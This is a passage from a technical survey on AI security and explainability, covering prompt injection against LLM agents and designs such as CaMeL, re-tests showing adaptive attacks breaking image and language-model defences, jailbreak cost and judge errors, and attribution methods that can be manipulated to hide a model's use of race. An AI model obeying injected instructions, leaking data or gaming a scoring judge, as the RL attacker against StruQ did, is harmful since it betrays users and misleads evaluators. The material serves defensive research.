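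The weakness comes from the way a language model receives text. The software around it joins the developer's instructions s, the user's request u and the retrieved document d into a single sequence of tokens. The model then computes

p(next token | s, u, d).

Attention heads can carry information from any earlier position, so a sentence in d can influence every later token, just as one in u can. No part of the network receives only commands or only data. By contrast, a database program can take a command and its data through separate inputs and never run the data as a command.

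Developers can put markers around a document and tell the model not to obey anything inside them. But the markers and the warning are tokens in the same sequence as the document. They make the model less likely to obey instructions in the document but don't rule it out, and an attacker can keep searching for wording that works. Developers can also train a model to keep instructions and data apart, but this too produces only a tendency, which attacks designed against the training can overcome. Shkolnikov concludes in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) that ordinary program code outside the model has to decide which actions are allowed.

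### Limiting what a fooled model can do

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a well-known design of this kind. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts: a planning model that sees only the user's request, a "quarantined" model that reads untrusted text but cannot use tools, and an interpreter that runs the plan and checks each action. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the meeting notes to the address in Ben's latest email. The agent could work as follows:

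1. The planning model writes a short program: fetch Ben's latest email, extract an address from it, fetch the notes, and send them to that address. It has not seen the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its contents as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts an address. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the recipient, the contents and their labels against a security policy. The policy might allow the notes to go only to people who attended the meeting.

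An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox doesn't affect the plan, because the planning model never reads it. The instruction could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, so the design also needs labels and a policy. Without them, the planner would send the notes to the wrong person while following the original plan exactly.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL blocked nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, and completed about as many tasks as an ordinary agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than marking untrusted text, repeating the user's instructions or filtering the available tools, with a modest drop in completed tasks. Some drop is hard to avoid in a design that fixes the plan first. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email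 requests, the right plan depends on text that the planner must not see.

The protection can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a system in which one agent reads a database, a second coordinates the work and a third sends email. An attacker plants an instruction in the database. The first two agents receive it as tool output, so CaMeL labels it untrusted. The label is lost when the coordinator passes the text to the email agent, which receives it as part of its user request. The email agent's planner then reads the instruction and can send private information to the attacker, even though each agent has applied CaMeL's rules correctly.

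Shkolnikov's design makes such labels permanent. It gives every input a level of trust according to where it came from, in descending order: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Ordinary code then applies fixed rules:

- A value derived from several inputs gets the lowest trust level among them. A summary of a trusted document and a web page counts as web content.
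- Intermediate steps cannot remove or raise a label. Only a separate authorisation, which text cannot forge, can raise it.
- The instruction from the most trusted source determines the task.
- An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough.

There are only a few trust levels, so Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that untrusted text cannot change the task or authorise an action. The proof holds for any model, even one whose supplier trained it to cooperate with attackers. It assumes that the software assigns the labels correctly and that nobody has tampered with the code that checks or carries out actions.

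### False answers and permitted harm

The proof does not cover what the model writes. A fooled agent that cannot send money may still give its user a false account number. If the user then sends money to that account, the attack succeeds without any unauthorised action by the agent.

Shkolnikov reduces this risk with a second layer, which is not guaranteed to work. Before the model answers, it rewrites each less trusted input as plain factual statements and drops any commands. The software then marks each input with its trust level. In tests on Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, this raised the share of injection attacks the model withstood from 27% to 94% and lowered answer quality by about 4%. The share was 87% against attackers who adapted to the defence. The remaining 13% of attacks reached the answer, but none could trigger an action.

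Removing commands does not help when a web page states a falsehood, but Shkolnikov's system can tell the user where a claim came from. In one example, a retrieved document about the Sydney Opera House does not mention guided tours, but a web page does, and the answer attributes the information to "a web source". Such attributions rose from 0% to 92% of the cases tested. A reader who knows the source can check it, but the claim may still be wrong.

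Permissions also block only what their policy forbids. If the policy lets an agent email anyone in the company, an injected instruction in the quarantined text may still change what a permitted message contains. A stricter policy would stop more attacks but also more legitimate work. Permissions offer little protection against a user who wants instructions for a weapon, because the harm is in the answer itself, which the agent can give without tools.

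## How robustness claims are tested and why many failed

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that someone has tried. If the best of them fools a classifier on 30% of images, a better attack will fool it on at least 30%, and possibly on all of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack within the threat model can succeed. Experiments cannot show this, though a certificate can for the perturbation budget it covers.

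Testers can estimate robustness more accurately by running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if none of them fools the network. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on half the images, but on different halves. Testing with either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tries both reduces it to zero.

### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of the loss to find input changes that fool a network. A defence causes gradient masking when it makes this gradient useless to attackers. The network may be as easy to fool as before, but PGD no longer finds the changes that fool it, so the network's robust accuracy looks high.

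Multiplying a network's scores by a constant can make an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) fail without making the network more robust, as Croce and Hein (2020) show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Suppose a network scores "cat" 2 points above "dog", which gives "cat" a probability p of 0.88. The slope of the loss −ln p with respect to each pixel is proportional to 1 − p, or 0.12. If both scores are multiplied by 100, the network still gives the same answer to every image, so the same changes fool it. But the gap is now 200 points and 1 − p is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD changes each pixel according to the sign of its slope, so it leaves a pixel with a slope of zero unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy, an improved version of PGD that used this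 loss left robust accuracy at 79.7%. A combination of four attacks lowered it to 40.2%.

Some designers mask gradients on purpose. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the loss jumps between flat steps, and the slope on one step does not predict the loss on the next. The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) averaged the slopes at 20,000 random points around the image to find the overall direction, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does much better, probably because the defence also prevented the attacks used in training from producing strong examples.

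Athalye and colleagues list several test results that suggest gradient masking. A single-step attack may beat PGD, or an attack without access to the weights may beat one with access. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. An attack's success rate may stop rising as larger changes to the image are allowed, or stay below 100% even when the changes are unlimited. Croce and Hein's results for the k-Winners-Take-All defense fit this pattern. A gradient-free attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%, while a gradient-based attack left it at 79.3%, the same as on clean images.

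### Re-tests of image defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers claimed that all nine resisted attackers with white-box access, but gave no formal proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of these completely and one partly.

They used two main techniques. Some defences use a processing step that has no useful slope, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the compression as usual but calculates slopes as if compression had left the image unchanged, which works because the compressed image looks much like the original. Other defences make random changes, so the attacker averages the slopes over many random draws. One such defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible.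 Averaging cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The two defences that kept their robustness when re-tested were both forms of adversarial training. A third method combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels, and its designers reported 80% robust accuracy. In the re-test, it reached 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Their attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, and most of the defences added no robustness.

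These re-tests required no new techniques. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting the attack to the new defence. One defence, for example, flagged images whose scores shifted unusually when it added noise. PGD makes a network abnormally confident in its wrong answer, so the defence caught many PGD images. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of the ordinary image. After they also allowed for the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the defence detected none of the altered images.

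Croce and Hein tried to make good testing depend less on such ingenuity. Their AutoAttack, now the standard test on RobustBench, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers cannot weaken the test by tuning it poorly. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a loss that divides the gap between the top scores by another gap between scores, so multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth tries random changes without using slopes.

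Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Networks trained with standard adversarial training lost much less accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, and the TRADES network fell from 56.4% to 53.1%.

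By 2022, RobustBench had AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic test can replace one designed for the specific defence. For example, AutoAttack reduced a k-Winners-Take-All network's robust accuracy to 18.5%, but an attack designed for that network reduced it to almost zero.

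### Twelve language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that later research on language models repeated the earlier mistakes. Many papers tested defences on fixed lists of known attack prompts, or ran general-purpose attacks with little computing power.

Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing the attacks they thought most likely to work against each. Their automated attacks generate prompts, score the results and use the best prompts to generate better ones. In the search attack, a language model rewrites promising prompts. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model also updates its weights based on what works. They also ran a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to hijack defended agents.

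| Kind of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% each |
| Wording added to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Further training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Further training | StruQ | 100% |
| Further training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
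| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Their success rates were as low as 1% against Spotlighting, which marks off parts of the prompt so that the model can tell them apart, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks.

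On a selected set of challenges, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants succeeded on all of them. The human result counts a challenge as broken if anyone in the group succeeded, so it does not mean that a typical attacker would succeed every time. This result is more relevant to a widely used product, where many people may look for a weakness and one of them can publish it.

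Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers considerable help. For example, the search attack received each detector's confidence score, which a company could keep private. Secrecy did less to protect MELON, which the search attack defeated 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence. The twelve defences also did not include permission systems such as CaMeL or the constitutional classifiers built for Claude, so the results are weak evidence of how those would perform. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

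Many of the failed defences had passed peer review. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences accepted at leading conferences because acceptance meant that independent reviewers considered the work sound. Of the twelve language-model defences, NeurIPS had accepted circuit breakers and ICML had accepted MELON. A reviewer who reads that an attack failed often cannot tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak. Finding out may take a new attack, which requires working code and much more time than a review usually allows. Access to code has improved. Only four of the nine defences in the 2018 study had complete public code, but Tramèr and colleagues could get code for all thirteen defences they studied.

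The re-tests do not show how often published defences fail in general, because the researchers chose which ones to attack. In the broadest sample, Croce and Hein's, 36 of 49 networks lost 10 points or less.

### Attackers with limited budgets

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object that real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks that are worth the cost. If one model breaks on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test with ten attempts scores both as 100% broken. In other areas of computer security, engineers measure a system's work factor, the effort needed to break it. On this view, a defence that cannot stop every attack can still be useful if it makes attacks too expensive.

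Athalye and colleagues had already rejected artificial limits on an attacker's computation. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept that computational difficulty can provide security, as in cryptography, where an attack may need more computation than current technology can deliver. But they argue that a defence does not deserve the same confidence if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

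Ehghaghi and colleagues propose a middle course of reporting how attack success grows with computation. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL arithmetic operations to process L tokens, and calculating gradients takes about another 4NL. Counting operations puts different attacks on one scale. Each step of their gradient search runs the model on 128 candidate prompts, while a template attack puts the request into a ready-made jailbreak and runs the model once. The table shows the average computation, in trillions of operations, needed for an attack to succeed on half the requests in HarmBench. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training.

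| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting by a second model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 SafeRL, 4 billion | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

An attacker who could choose the method would use templates against all four models. Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model by gradient search takes twenty times as much computation as breaking the smaller one, but much of this increase comes from the model's size, because each pass through a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much computation. SafeRL's extra training increased the computation needed for template attacks by only 16% and made gradient search easier.

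The attacks also need little computation in absolute terms. Gradient search took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. None of these models would count as secure by Nasr and colleagues' standard. The computation figures are upper limits, since Ehghaghi and colleagues used three standard attacks and a better one might need less. Their measure leaves out the time people spend inventing an attack, which could be the largest part of the effort for a new jailbreak and close to nothing for one already posted online.

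### Repeated attempts

A low success rate for a single attempt offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. When each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is 50% after 69 attempts and about 99.3% after 500.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because some requests are much harder to get past a model than others. If a model always answers 1% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, repeating a request never raises the success rate above 1%. The layered defence tested by Bayoumi and colleagues falls between this case and full independence. Ten independent attempts at the 9.7% success rate of fixed prompts would succeed on 64% of requests, but their attacker, given ten tries, succeeded on only 45.0%.

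Most of the increase came from repeated attempts rather than from learning from the model's replies. In a separate run on 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the replies still succeeded on 41. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by limiting attempts on the models they host.

### Faulty prompts and judges

Fixed sets of prompts become less informative as developers train models to refuse them. Bayoumi and colleagues excluded two popular sets because models without added defences already refused almost every prompt, with attack success of 0.7% and 2.2%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, had a similar problem with jailbreak scores because 11 of 22 models refused every request. A fixed set can also mislead someone choosing between defences. On one of the two models Bayoumi and colleagues tested, a fixed set ranked two defences in the opposite order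 from the repeated attacks.

Many harmful requests in these sets also contain obvious cues, such as unusual wording, and a model can learn to refuse based on those cues without recognising the harmful purpose. *Intent Laundering* (2026) tested requests reworded to remove them. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 11% to 78.5% after one revision and to 93% after five.

Mistakes by the language models that judge attacks can inflate a success rate, which is then no longer a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with human ratings of 6,642 answers from four models under five kinds of attack, all of which an automatic judge had already classified as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with that judge on only 1,437 answers, or 22%, although the paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless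 answers.

The study then tested four other judges on a selection of answers, half harmful and half harmless, and their average accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining judges did not solve the problem because they often made the same mistakes. The judges are probably more accurate in general use, since the selection left out plain refusals that the first judge had correctly passed as harmless. For the same reason, the study could not measure how often that judge missed harmful answers.

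Judging errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, can try 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any answer as harmful. If every answer is harmless but the judge wrongly flags one in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm is above 99.99%, so the attack appears to work. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for judging errors and the lowest after it.

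*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request and correcting the success rate for the judge's error rate. If an attack appears to succeed on 80% of requests but only a quarter of flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 20%. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so judging errors are unlikely to explain their results. The check mattered because their reinforcement-learning attacker had learned to score highly against StruQ by repeating a string many times, and those scores were not evidence about the defence's robustness.

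Technical details such as the conversation format or the precision of the weights can also change the results. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) notes that researchers have not standardised these settings and often do not report them clearly.

### Safety scores and general ability

A model can also do better on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each chat model. They then compared how the models ranked on ability with how they ranked on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

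More capable models mostly scored higher on robustness tests with fixed questions or images. The correlation between capability and score was 81.5% for ANLI, a set of language questions written to fool earlier models. For ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are difficult for classifiers, the correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy was 97.9%. A developer could raise either score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety.

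Tests that attack the model gave different results. Robustness to three kinds of jailbreak correlated negatively with capability (−28% to −43%), so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. For PGD attacks on ImageNet classifiers, the correlation was −42%, which fits the loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training. Ren and colleagues caution that a benchmark with a low correlation could still measure the wrong thing.

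More recent results suggest that a model's safety depends more on its developer than on its ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that models with similar ability scores differed in safety depending on which organisation had made them. Among models from the same organisation, the average correlation between ability and safety was −0.14 on a measure of misalignment and +0.26 on jailbreaks. These averages come from only six organisations, and the direction of the correlation varied between them.

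### How realistic the attacks are

Limiting changes to 8/255 per pixel gives researchers a precise problem on which they can compare defences and prove results. Attackers have a reason to respect such a limit only if someone would notice a larger change, for instance when a person also checks the image. Someone trying to fool a camera can often put a sticker on an object or photograph it from an odd angle instead. Tests with a small limit are much better at showing that a defence fails than that it is safe in use, because an attacker with more freedom can make the same small changes as well as others.

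Gradient search has a similar weakness when used to test language models. Bayoumi and colleagues note that the text it adds to a prompt is unreadable and unlike anything a user would send, whereas a second language model can write attacks that look like ordinary conversation. A filter that blocks garbled text could therefore score well against gradient search but fail to stop a persuasive request written in plain language.

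Nasr and colleagues argue that testers of language models should learn from computer security, where skilled people usually find the best attacks with help from software. Image classifiers were unusual because a simple algorithm such as PGD could beat any human attacker. For language models, they found gradient methods unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on the text, along with human testers who know the details of the defence.

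Systems that accept both images and text can be attacked through altered pixels as well as deceptive prompts. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence for such systems yet combines provable guarantees, scalability to large models and practical robustness across the attacks they face. Certificates from randomized smoothing, for instance, typically cover only some of the changes that are too small for people to notice.

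## Explaining a decision by its inputs

An attack can show that a classifier fails, but it rarely reveals what the classifier relied on. Attribution methods address this by scoring each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heat map, or saliency map, laid over the picture.

Developers use attributions to find out whether a model relies on the wrong cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that based its decisions on the type of scanner. Attributions can also give someone, such as a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a model, grounds to trust or contest a single decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) treats trust in a model and trust in one prediction as separate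 problems, since a sensible explanation for one patient is weak evidence that the model will work well for others.

### Four ways to score the inputs

The simplest attribution is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the model's score f for a label changes as one input xᵢ changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where this misleads. Suppose f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient there attributes none of the increase to x.

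Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It adds up the slopes along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores for all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no gradients and works on any classifier:

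1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and run the model on each.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula g that uses only a few patches, by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

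Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Start with every input at its baseline, switch the inputs to their real values one at a time, and credit each with the change it causes. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs switched before i, and v(S) is the output with only those inputs switched. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when both of its two inputs are 1. The input that switches second raises the output from 0 to 1 and is credited with the whole increase. Each input is second in one of the two orders, so each gets an average credit of 0.5, although removing either one alone lowers the output from 1 to 0. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations to run, so the widely used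 SHAP method approximates the values.

The table shows the results of three of the methods for this model and two others. Both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0. The slopes are calculated from the formulas x₁x₂ for "both" and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for "either", which give the right answers whenever the inputs are 0 or 1.

| Model | Fall in output if one input goes to 0 | Gradient, each input | Integrated gradients, each | Shapley value, each |
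|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 if either input is 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for all three models. Completeness requires the scores to sum to 1, and the two inputs play identical roles, so each must get 0.5. LIME also gives 0.5 throughout if it weights all four on-off combinations equally. If it weights copies close to the original input much more heavily, its scores approach those in the second column. LIME's scores therefore depend on a setting that the reader of the explanation may never see.

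These methods can also give different results for the same decision. When a model that returns the smaller of two inputs is given 1 and 3, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

### Heat maps from scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of an ImageNet classifier with random numbers in 17 steps, from the last layer back to the first, and compared the new heat maps with the originals. By the end the network had lost everything it learned in training, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely.

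Plain gradients changed substantially, as did Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers, hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird's shape stays visible even when the gradients are random.

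The second check in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used networks trained to memorise shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces similar pictures. Someone who expects a network to look at the bird in a photo may therefore accept the bird's outline as an explanation of the network's decision.

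*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* disputes how far these results generalise. The 2021 paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed the modified check. A failure on single-object images is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, so it is also weak evidence in a method's favour.

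### Whether people find the wrong cue

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same predictions with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study used a cue that is easy to recognise, and it had no comparison group, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change.

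In a harder test, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) planted cues such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in training images. They counted a model as reliant on a cue if adding the cue to other images switched the model's answer to the class linked to that cue more than 85% of the time. They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, after telling only some of them about possible false cues.

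Among people who were not warned, median confidence in the flawed models was 4 for those who saw only predictions and 3, the middle of the scale, for those who saw any of three kinds of explanation. Among those who were warned, only users of TCAV, which tests for a concept the user names in advance, rejected the flawed models, with a median of 2. Heat maps also tended to raise false alarms by highlighting a tag even when the model ignored it.

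A heat map cannot highlight a cue that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, could not reveal the reason when applied to a photograph without the patch. The paper's method instead scores the pixels of training images, and it gave the patch more importance as the model came to depend on it.

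Heat maps may contain more information than people can use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) trained a second classifier to tell from heat maps whether a model relied on a planted cue. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But for each cue, it learned from 70 models known to rely on that cue and 70 known not to, so it offers little help with cues nobody has thought of.

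*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps. Of the 47 that also tested people without heat maps, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm and 70% found no effect on at least one measure. These shares overlap because many studies reported several outcomes, and they do not measure effect size. The benefits were most consistent when the task was to detect a bias or bug. Heat maps did not help people understand why a model confused two similar species of fox, perhaps because they show where a model found its evidence but not how it used that evidence.

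Heat maps can make people agree with a wrong prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), people who saw heat maps while judging a model's dog-breed labels did worse than the model alone. Showing three similar training images worked at least as well as heat maps.

### Changing the explanation but keeping the answer

Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every photograph a model will receive. Then f = x₁ and f = 5x₁ − 4x₂ always give the same output, but the gradient is (1, 0) for the first model and (5, −4) for the second. Many regularities of this kind hold approximately in real photographs, so a developer can change an explanation considerably without changing the model's answers on ordinary photographs.

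Researchers have manipulated the heat maps used to explain a network's decisions. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues made a heat map resemble a picture of their choice by changing the image too slightly for people to notice, while the network's output stayed almost the same. Heo and colleagues instead retrained the network so that its heat maps highlighted different parts of the image, with little loss of accuracy.

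LIME and SHAP have a different weakness. They run the model on artificial inputs, which a model can learn to recognise. Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 to build classifiers that used race to decide on real records but an unrelated feature on artificial ones. The explanations often pointed to the unrelated feature. This is a serious problem for someone contesting a decision, since the company that supplies the explanation may have a reason to hide how its model decides.

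### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An attribution can mislead even when nobody has tampered with it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their attributions.

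Suppose two models each take one input, x, and output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1. Model A's output rises steadily between the two points, while model B's climbs to 1.5 and then falls back to 1. Completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models, but a slight increase in x would raise A's output and lower B's.

Someone who sees only the score must treat A and B alike. Whatever rule they use, they will conclude "increasing x raises the output" as often when it is false as when it is true, which is no better than guessing. The proof uses linearity to extend this result to many inputs.

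The result depends on two assumptions. The class of possible models must include functions that bend like B, a condition neural networks easily meet. The baseline must also be far enough from the input for the bend to fit outside the small region the user is asking about.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they fail on networks people actually train. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete and directly measure the effect of a tiny change. It also doesn't apply to purely linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. Completeness is useful for dividing up a total, such as an insurance premium that a model calculates from several facts about a customer.

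Reading such a score as a prediction is risky. If a rejected loan applicant's income has a score of −0.3, a higher income would not necessarily have helped. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then running the model repeatedly to answer it, in this case with different incomes. This simple approach can do better than elaborate attribution methods, but the user has to know which change to try, and a developer who has never suspected the scanner type will not think to vary it.

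*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result for very simple functions that involve a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of individual ones. For the model that needs both inputs, a group score could give the pair a credit of 1 instead of splitting an effect that neither input has alone.

### Attribution for language models

Each token of a language model's answer needs its own attribution. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, scoring the prompt tokens alone gives 200,000 numbers. Removing words also creates text unlike anything in training, and Sundararajan and colleagues had already suspected that unfamiliar combinations of inputs could distort Shapley values.

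Attention weights measure how strongly an attention head draws on each position. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether these weights explain a model's predictions, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Jain and Wallace found that very different weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that adjusting the weights separately for each input is much easier than training a model that would produce them. Attention can still suggest which words to test, but testing them requires changing something and observing the effect.

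Evidence is mixed on whether text explanations help people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people worked with a text classifier. All three kinds of explanation improved people's accuracy at detecting deceptive text. They helped little with judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost no information that people could not already see. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, to find out what information they lack. Both tasks had short, fixed answers, so the results may not apply to a chatbot's advice.

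Other methods attribute an answer to the training data. OLMoTrace, a tool surveyed by Barez and colleagues, searches the training data for passages that match a model's output word for word. A match can reveal copying, but it does not prove that the passage caused the answer, since the model might have written the same words without it. Influence methods estimate a passage's effect on the answer from gradients or by retraining the model on different data. Both approaches require access to the training data, which most developers keep private.

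### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read directly, instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user may not know which. Rudin also argued that simple models need not be less accurate. A few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

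Ribeiro and colleagues had accepted part of this three years earlier. They wrote that a completely faithful explanation is often impossible unless it describes the whole model, and aimed only for one that is accurate near a particular input. They wanted a method that worked for any classifier, because many of the best ones were not interpretable. They also pointed out that a linear model with thousands of relevant inputs is hard to understand, even though every weight is visible.

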